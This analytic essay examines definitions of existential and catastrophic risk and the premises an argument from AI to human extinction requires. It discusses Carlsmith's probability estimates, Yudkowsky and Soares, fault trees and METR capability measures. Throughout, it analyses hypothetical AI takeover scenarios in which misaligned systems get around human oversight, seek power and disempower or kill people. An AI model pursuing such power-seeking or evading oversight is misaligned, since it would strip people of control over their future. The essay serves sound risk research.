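# Catastrophic and Existential Risk from AI: What an Argument for Human Extinction Has to Show

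## What is the difference between a catastrophic and an existential risk?

Researchers who study threats to humanity distinguish global catastrophes from existential ones. A global catastrophe does very great harm across the world, but humanity could still recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The difference is large, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of the world's eight billion people would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but about 800,000 people would survive. It would be a global catastrophe, and would become existential only if the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild.

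Advanced artificial intelligence is one suspected cause of such disasters, along with nuclear war, engineered pathogens and asteroid impacts. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports the letter in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, and adds that many research leaders think extinction from AI is highly unlikely. A warning of extinction, like the one in the letter, is harder to support than a warning of mass death. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide extinction into three steps: a threat starts to cause damage, it grows to the scale of a global catastrophe, and it reaches everyone. Evidence that AI could cause a worldwide disaster bears on the first two steps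 but does not show whether the disaster would reach everyone.

### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. For a country or a people, a recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. The paper classes the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable. It calls a risk "existential" only if it is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become.

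Bostrom classed some terrible events as "endurable", including a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He also said that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, though it might be terminal for the cities it hit.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording to define an existential risk as one that could cause the "premature" extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes the end that physics will impose on any civilisation. Bostrom would call it an existential success if humanity realised a reasonably large part of its potential and then perished in the heat death of the universe. The word "desirable"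 requires a value judgment, since people may disagree about which futures are worth having.

In the same paper he listed four classes of existential risk: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest control over nature that is feasible). In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what the future could have held. In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes irreversibly wrong.

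In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is the shortest definition in common use. He deliberately left the threshold vague. He includes cases in which some minor kinds of flourishing survive, or "some remote chance of recovery" remains, as long as the greater part of the potential is gone. The research group Convergence Analysis reproduces this passage in a guide to these terms, whose author would prefer the definition to say "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, so that nobody reads "destruction" as total.

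"Global catastrophic risk" has never had a definition as precise as these. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used it loosely, for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they proposed that a disaster would qualify if it killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a body that reports on such risks, sets the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people, or 80 times as many deaths. The influenza of 1918 killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 percent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. In this loose sense, extinction is also a global catastrophe, the worst one. Contrasting global catastrophe with existential catastrophe requires the narrower sense, in which recovery remains possible.

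### A risk is a possibility, a catastrophe is an event

An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) draws this distinction, but writers in the field still confuse the two. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on engineered pandemics that assumes each pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this would mean that only one pandemic in ten thousand carries any risk of extinction, which is implausible because every global pandemic carries at least some. The intended assumption was presumably that one pandemic in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe.

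Strictly, "AI is an existential risk" is a modest claim. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats risk as a matter of what people can reasonably believe given what they know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because nobody could then rule the outcome out. By that standard, a person can agree that AI poses an existential risk while putting the probability at one in a million. Saying that AI *will* cause extinction, or probably will, is a different claim and needs a different argument.

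### Three existential outcomes

Ord groups existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on how AI might contribute to such outcomes, also includes extinction and collapse, but its third outcome is permanent disempowerment. None of the preprint's three outcomes implies either of the others.

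Human extinction means that no human being is left alive. An engineered disease that killed everyone within a few months could cause extinction without people first living in the ruins of civilization or under the rule of a machine. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from the loss of a population that can sustain itself by reproduction. A few scattered survivors may be doomed, but showing this requires further assumptions about biology and the technology they still have.

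Unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to rebuild a civilisation. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. The survivors may still govern themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki would count humanity as having recovered if it regained the capacities that a viable civilisation needs, even if today's states and industries did not return.

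In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose any real influence over the future, with no way of regaining it. They might be numerous, healthy and rich, but AI systems would settle every question with lasting consequences, and people would have no realistic means of overruling or replacing those systems. This could happen without any disaster. Institutions might hand over one decision after another because the AI system was faster or more reliable, each time for a sensible reason, until people could no longer take the decisions back. This slow version is called gradual disempowerment.

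Ord's dystopia overlaps with disempowerment, but each can occur without the other. A human dictator could run a permanent dystopia without any AI system in charge, and a disempowered humanity could live in comfort. It is debatable whether the comfortable case is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki count it only if the loss of influence is large and lasting enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and they accept that this requires a judgment about which forms of influence matter.

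Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. The probability of an existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and may be much higher, so an estimate of one cannot be used as an estimate of the other.

### Greaves on extinction and lost value

Greaves starts from a simpler definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds several faults in it. The definition has to specify premature extinction, because humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. It also shouldn't depend on the survival of one biological species. If people evolved over a long period into a different species with lives at least as good, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing terrible would necessarily have happened. Correcting both faults gives "the premature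 extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

The repaired definition is still too narrow. It excludes humanity living at subsistence level forever, and a totalitarian regime using advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, though either might be about as bad as extinction. Greaves therefore turns to definitions based on lost value, in which an existential catastrophe is any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She recognises that this benchmark works only for those who think premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some views in population ethics deny.

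On one version of this approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be sure at the time which events qualified, because a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after a decade. The definition could also make a good deed an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road would be one if it changed, through a long chain of accidents, which people were later born, and one of them founded a permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks this is strange, but not a reason to reject the definition.

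She prefers a version that uses expected value, the average of the possible futures weighted by how probable each is on the evidence. In simplified notation, an event qualifies when

V(now) − V(event) > α × (V(now) − V(extinction))

Here V(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(event) is what it would be if the event happened, and V(extinction) is what it would be if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. The fraction α is large; Greaves suggests 90 percent but would also accept 50.

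For illustration, suppose V(now) is 100, V(extinction) is 0 and α is 90 percent, so an event is existential if it pushes the expected value below 10. Suppose also that after the disaster that leaves 800,000 people alive, rebuilding would restore the whole value of the future and failing to rebuild would leave almost none. If the survivors have a 95 percent chance of rebuilding, the expected value is about 95 and the disaster is not existential. If their chance is 5 percent, the expected value is about 5 and the disaster is existential, even though it kills the same number of people.

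Greaves criticises definitions based on "potential" for the same reason. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown destroys hardly any potential, because the best future is still possible. Yet such a takeover seems a clear case of existential catastrophe. If potential instead depends on probabilities, it amounts to expected value, and she prefers that plainer term.

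Another case shows why Greaves defines the loss by what an event causes. A dictatorship uses powerful AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else stays hopeful until the public finds out years later. The discovery sharply lowers people's expectations, but it is only evidence of the catastrophe, which happened when the dictatorship became impossible to overthrow. Greaves therefore uses counterfactual imaging, a method from decision theory for calculating how probabilities would change if an event happened, counting only what the event would cause and not what it would reveal.

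### What "permanent" adds

Extinction is permanent because it leaves no survivors who could recover. "Permanent extinction" is therefore redundant, unless one is asking whether someone else might take humanity's place.

In the easy case, humanity's own descendants replace it. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes *Homo sapiens* evolving over millions of years into a better species, and calls the difficulty the "Problem of Good Extinction". An unrelated species might also evolve after humans were gone. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom says this could happen in the billion or so years that the Earth may stay habitable, but he thinks it is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died out too. A new intelligent species also might not have the qualities that people have reason to value.

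AI is hard to classify because a machine that killed everyone and kept operating would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so the event might not count as "extinction" as Bostrom defines it. It would still be an existential catastrophe if the machine's future held little of value. Bostrom gives the example of machines without consciousness that replace biological minds, leaving a wealthy world with arguably nobody in it to benefit. Greaves notes that even an AI without feelings might create vast numbers of beings with good lives, in which case human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe in her sense. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem by assuming that the end of the human species would also end the prospects that matter. The plain meaning of extinction is more useful for an argument about whether AI would kill everyone, because it doesn't require deciding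 which successors would count.

The claim that a collapse or disempowerment would be permanent needs its own support. Bostrom remarks that one would ordinarily expect people to rebuild civilisation even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why people would not rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki require the same explanation in arguments about AI. A society's failure to recover within 200 years does not show that it never will, and a low estimated chance of recovery is not the same as irreversibility.

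How strictly to read "permanent" is less settled. Ord's "remote chance of recovery" and Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape both fall short of literal permanence, and a definition that required recovery to be impossible would hardly ever apply. Greaves still includes "permanent" in her preferred definition, to exclude losses that are enormous but temporary. In her example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people in this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but it would be over by 2200, whereas the scenarios that worry people make the whole future worse.

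Permanence also affects how we date an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis points out that Ord dates it to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm. If humanity were disempowered, it could pass that point without anyone noticing.

### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question. The machine need not be hostile to do this. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's more recent account, a highly capable system might get around human oversight because it obstructs the system's task, and might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard for whether people survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that AI could also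 contribute to a global catastrophe without being misaligned, for example if humans use it in warfare or if it speeds up dangerous science.

An AI takeover is an event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, against human wishes. The term applies regardless of how many people die. Everyone might be killed during the takeover or long afterwards, or people might live on under the systems' rule. If people later regained control, the takeover might not count as an existential catastrophe.

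## Which premises does an argument from AI to extinction need?

An AI takeover could leave people alive, so an argument that AI will cause human extinction needs premises that an argument that AI will take over does not. Speakers on AI risk often leave premises out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the reasoning relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out about a tenth of their factual premises and a third of their causal ones. These shares are approximate, because the models inferred the missing premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, so the causal premises are the most worth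 stating.

For extinction by misaligned AI, the full chain has eight premises:

1. People build very capable AI systems, able to do the kinds of work that bring power in the real world.
2. At least one of these systems acts on aims of its own, making plans and carrying them out.
3. Those aims conflict with what people want or need.
4. Safeguards fail. Developers miss the problem before they deploy the system, and nobody corrects it in time afterwards.
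5. The system, or several systems together, gains decisive power, so that people can no longer overrule it.
6. It then kills people in very large numbers, on purpose or as a side effect of something else.
7. It has the means to reach everyone, including people in remote or protected places.
8. Nobody survives, and nobody stops the process before it is complete.

The outcomes defined earlier need different parts of this chain.

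| Outcome | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 1 to 4, if the failure does enough damage |
| AI takeover | 1 to 5 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1 to 5, and people never regain control |
| Human extinction | 1 to 8 |

An argument for catastrophe does not need premise 5. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) distinguishes a "decisive" strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a "major" one, which is only enough to endanger human society. A system with a major advantage might do enormous damage before people defeated it. Premise 6 adds mass death, but the first six premises could all be true in the disaster that leaves 800,000 people alive, so only an argument for extinction needs premises 7 and 8.

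Most published arguments do not include premise 6. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out each argument in numbered steps, and none includes a step in which every person dies. One argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals through superior cognition and coordination, and concludes that AI "will dominate humans". Another concludes that AI systems will control most of the future and direct it against human values. Grace and Young list an objection that applies to the step from dominance to death: powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

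*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", according to which humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Evidence that people would lose control supports the claim that one of these outcomes would follow, but it does not show which. Someone could therefore accept the doctrine and still think extinction unlikely.

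### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to assign a probability to each step is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers what he calls APS systems ("advanced, planning, strategically aware"), which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. They understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve.

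His argument concerns what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities together gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
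| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

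Carlsmith was least sure about the middle premises. On premise 3, he expected developers to have trouble controlling a system's objectives, because training selects for measurable behaviour rather than setting the objectives directly. But he also thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would catch many problems. On premise 4, he expected earlier and smaller failures to alert people, though he doubted that every developer would hold back.

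Premise 5 marks a large jump in severity. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars, and Bostrom and Ćirković suggested a loss of 10 trillion dollars as a threshold for a global catastrophe. Carlsmith thought that people might well contain trillion-dollar failures by recalling products, passing laws or even banning some systems worldwide. They might also fail to contain them, for instance if AI capabilities rose too quickly for anyone to learn from earlier failures, or if safer systems cost so much more that careful developers could not compete.

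Carlsmith's argument has no premise that everyone dies. He mentions extinction as one way AI systems might remove human opposition, but adds that a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. His fifth premise would be true even if eight billion people were alive but had no control.

The sixth premise is a value judgement. Someone could accept the first five and deny the sixth because they think the AI systems would create a good future. For example, all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to want what is objectively right. Carlsmith considers this a bad reason for optimism and gives the premise a probability of 95 percent, though he admits he has not thought about it much. An argument for extinction must replace this premise with the factual claim that AI systems that had disempowered humanity would kill everyone. Multiplying the probability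 of that claim by the 5.4 percent in the fifth row gives the chance of extinction by this route. Carlsmith doesn't estimate what fraction of such takeovers would kill everyone, so the fractions used here are invented. If half did, his figures would imply a 2.7 percent chance of extinction, and if one in ten did, about 0.5 percent.

The figures date from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. If a reader now regards the first two premises as settled, the remaining four original figures multiply to about 10 percent. Even in 2021 he called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and he noted that the people he talked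 to most about the subject, who were also his friends and colleagues, were far more likely than others to worry about it. Both are reasons to suspect that an estimate like his is too high, and he tried to allow for them roughly in his figures.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

One argument that does end in everyone's death is in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a bestselling book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligent AI for many years. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI on humanity's current path, literally everyone will die.

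The first part of their case resembles Carlsmith's. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome of building such a system, because developers train a modern AI until it behaves as they want and don't design its motives piece by piece. The resulting motives may differ from the ones they intended. An unsigned summary from Prometheus Root, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book as predicting AIs that will not hate people but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences that they pursue to the point of human extinction".

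The book relies on at least three further claims to get from loss of control to extinction. The first is that conflict between humans and such an AI is "near-inevitable", in the words of the book's abstract. Carlsmith allowed a 60 percent chance that his third premise, about the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways, was false. The second is that the AI's aims leave no room for people, so humans die if it pursues them fully. The third is that the contest would be extremely one-sided. According to the abstract, a superintelligence would crush humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

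The chess comparison supports premise 5 better than premises 7 and 8, because a program can beat a grandmaster without capturing every piece. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a much stronger player could take every piece if it had a reason to, but then the conclusion depends on the AI's reason as much as on its strength. The argument still has to rule out the possibility that an AI that had won would leave the last survivors alone because it had no use for their land or materials.

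The book's conclusion also assumes that superhuman AI is built, whereas Carlsmith's 5 percent factors in a 35 percent chance that APS systems would not even become feasible by 2070. Assuming they are feasible, his original figures give about 8 percent, which is still far from the near-certainty of the book's title and is for disempowerment rather than extinction. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), an introduction to a video on the subject, describes the claim as one about "the current trajectory", so a change in how developers build AI could make the conclusion false without making the reasoning wrong. One sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, endorses only the weaker claim that everyone "probably" dies, but thinks this is reason enough not to build such a system under anything like present conditions.

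### Splitting the probability at the catastrophe

Carlsmith's premises follow one kind of event from beginning to end. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the possible futures differently, according to whether AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe on the way. Let C be such a catastrophe, and let E be any of the three existential outcomes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment. In slightly simplified notation,

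P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C)

Here P(E | C) is the probability of an existential outcome given that the catastrophe has happened. The second term covers futures in which humanity loses its prospects without such a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.20, that 5 percent of such catastrophes end in an existential outcome, and that the chance of an existential outcome without one is 0.03. Then

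P(E) = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04

In this example, the total existential risk is 4 percent, and three quarters of it comes from futures with no catastrophe. Someone who worked only on preventing catastrophes would therefore miss most of the existential risk. Quoting the 20 percent chance of a catastrophe as the existential risk would overstate it by a factor of five.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, whether or not the events are independent. It holds for any probabilities, so it is not evidence about the size of the risk. It also does not show that the catastrophe caused the existential outcome, because the first term covers every future that contains both. For example, an AI-assisted pandemic might kill a large part of the world's population, and people might hand over their institutions to AI systems in the same century for unrelated reasons. Sienicki and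 Sienicki therefore ask for a separate account of how the catastrophe would lead to the existential outcome.

Whether a scenario falls in the first or second term depends on how C is defined. If C means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the sudden killing described by Yudkowsky and Soares falls in the first term, and a bloodless takeover of the kind Carlsmith allows falls in the second. If C also included any AI takeover, Carlsmith's case would move to the first term. The total probability would stay the same, but P(E | C) would change, so two people can give different values for it while agreeing about what will happen.

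Estimating the risk of extinction alone requires one more figure. In the example, suppose that a fifth of the existential outcomes following a catastrophe are extinctions, so that 1 percent of catastrophes kill everyone. The chance of extinction by this path is then 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.002, a twentieth of the total existential risk. The one-fifth share is invented, like the other figures, but any argument from "AI may cause a catastrophe" to "AI may kill everyone" needs a real estimate of it, or at least a reason to think that it is not tiny.

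P(E | C) can also rise while the total risk falls. If better monitoring prevented half of the catastrophes in the example, mostly ones from which people would have recovered, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, and the chance of a catastrophe that leads to an existential outcome would fall from 0.010 to 0.008. P(E | C) would rise from 5 to 8 percent because the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average, but the total risk would fall from 0.040 to 0.038. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging a safety measure by the conditional probability alone.

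### Long chains and correlated steps

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion needs several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions would be enough. A conjunctive argument's conclusion is at most as probable as its least probable condition, while a disjunctive argument's conclusion is at least as probable as its most probable condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Carlsmith's argument as a conjunctive example and a 2022 essay by Soares as a disjunctive one.

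Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps at 90 percent each give 35 percent, and ten at 70 percent give less than 3. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets out Yudkowsky's objection to such estimates, which is that a person who refuses to assign high probabilities to single steps can drive the product towards zero by adding steps. His example is Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination. In late March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance, which implied roughly 80 percent for winning enough delegates and 90 percent for then getting through the convention. Someone who considered those two figures separately could have thought both were overconfident.

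The main technical mistake is to treat steps as independent when they are correlated. As an invented example, suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a disaster needs three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of failing if control is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. On average, each fails half the time, and multiplying 50 percent three times gives 12.5 percent. The right answer is 36.5 percent, because the safeguards tend to fail together. If one fails, control is probably hard, so the chance that a second fails rises from 50 to 82 percent.

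Conditional probabilities solve this problem in principle, and Carlsmith used them, but people may still fail to adjust them enough. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) reproduces the explanation that the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Trump's path into stages, probably judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, when he should have imagined a world in which Trump had already won the earlier ones. Similarly, someone judging Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, and in which people would have reason to think less of their institutions than they do now.

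Carlsmith knew of this objection and tried to test for it by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he had deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the longer list. He also pointed out that a short argument can err in the other direction by hiding conditions that have to hold.

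Correlation matters just as much for the steps that only extinction needs. An AI system with technology and planning so superior that it overpowered every government at once would probably also be able to find scattered survivors, who would have little chance of stopping it. This superiority would make premises 5, 7 and 8 all likely, so treating them as independent would understate the danger. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. The argument is weaker if takeover requires less superiority. Carlsmith distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", and a group of systems that gained control through money, persuasion and economic dominance might fall well short of the second. Premise 6 is also less closely correlated with the others, because being able to kill everyone does not give a system a reason to do it.

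### Several routes to the same step

A single chain of premises also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki object to formulas that multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one score. A zero for autonomy would make the whole score zero, even though a malicious person could do great harm with a system that never acts on its own. Carlsmith accepts that his own argument has this limit. He treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because developers might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives.

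Kaj Sotala has pressed this objection furthest. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he answers critics who think the danger requires a whole series of events, in which an AI escapes, then becomes powerful enough to take over the world, then does so before anyone notices. He argues that there are several pathways, each sufficient by itself, so people would have to block all of them. Another post in the series describes four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage. In one, AI systems gradually take up a larger part of the economy, and each success gives people a stronger incentive to hand over more control. The routes can also combine, since a system that had slowly grown powerful might then find a way to become much more powerful suddenly.

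Engineers have a standard way of drawing such arguments, called a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that the method comes from the nuclear industry and works back from a failure of the whole system to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. An engineer can then identify the smallest sets of failures that would cause the accident. Barrett and Baum (2016) applied this kind of analysis to superintelligent AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

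A more recent example has an OR gate inside a longer chain. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists conditions for a very fast catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system. The system must either have the necessary knowledge at the start or acquire it quickly. Either way, it must then turn that knowledge into control quickly, become competent enough to do catastrophic harm, and misuse that competence. Luuk expects the second route to knowledge to fail where learning depends on slow physical experiments, but the first would remain open. The chain ends in "catastrophic supremacy", which means that the system has a world-shaping impact, so an argument for extinction would also have to show that no one survives.

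In a fault tree for extinction, an OR gate would combine the routes to power, and an AND gate would combine the result with the premises about killing everyone. Adding routes can then raise the chance of extinction only up to the chance that a takeover kills everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are two independent routes to takeover, each with a 10 percent chance, and that a tenth of takeovers kill everyone. The chance of takeover is 19 percent and the chance of extinction is 1.9 percent. With ten such routes, the chances rise to 65 percent and 6.5 percent. However many routes there are, the chance of extinction by takeover cannot exceed 10 percent, because only a tenth of takeovers kill everyone.

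Sotala's argument therefore does more to support takeover or catastrophe than extinction. Even for those outcomes, adding up routes has its own version of the multiple-stage problem, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. Small overestimates for each route add up to a large one for the total. If ten independent routes each have a 1 percent chance, the total is about 10 percent, but mistakenly putting each at 5 percent raises it to about 40 percent. Counting the same route twice also inflates the total. Grace and Young warn that their ten arguments often describe the same path to the same disaster in different terms, so the number of arguments is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

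Some routes to extinction don't involve takeover. For example, a person might use AI to design a pathogen, in which case the argument doesn't need premises 2, 3 or 5. One argument that Grace and Young collect is that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people. An estimate of extinction risk should include such routes, but each leads to extinction only if a pathogen or weapon reaches every person, despite whatever defences people have left.

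The chance of that last step may vary greatly from one route to another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" path, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over openly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact until they cross critical thresholds. A sudden attack by a superintelligence might be lethal enough to kill everyone. A long accumulation of failures gives people more time to adapt, and many might survive even if they lost their institutions or influence. Anyone who raises their estimate of the chance of extinction because of the slower path has to explain why it would kill everyone.

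## How far does evidence from present AI systems reach?

No AI system has taken over or caused mass death, so present systems can provide direct evidence about only the first four of the eight premises. These four concern capability, independent aims, conflict with what people want, and failed safeguards. Outside evaluators and AI developers collected a good deal of such evidence in 2025 and 2026.

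### How capable are the systems?

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, devised by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. To estimate it, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR timed people on software and research tasks, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. In simplified notation,

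P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for reliable work is shorter than h. If β were 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about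 a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons would grow roughly tenfold each year, compared with threefold at the earlier rate.

The measure covers a narrow range of work. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all its original tasks involved software engineering or research, so they left out persuasion and military strategy, which Carlsmith also counted among the skills that bring power. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

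Performance on real work is lower too. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50 percent horizon of just under an hour in March and a little under two and a half hours in October. The calculation is very rough because it uses only two points per month, but the October figure is far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check, and that forecasters who extend METR's curve greatly overestimate what AI can do in a workplace. He also finds that at 80 percent reliability OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more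 slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

Naam is right about the level, but the rough calculation above suggests that the 50 percent horizon at OpenAI still doubled about every five months. OpenAI's figures have their own weakness, because staff may have handed over different tasks as the agents improved. All these results support premise 1 for software and for parts of research. They don't bear on premise 3, because a system that can work unaided for a week might still do exactly what people asked.

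### AI systems that speed up AI research

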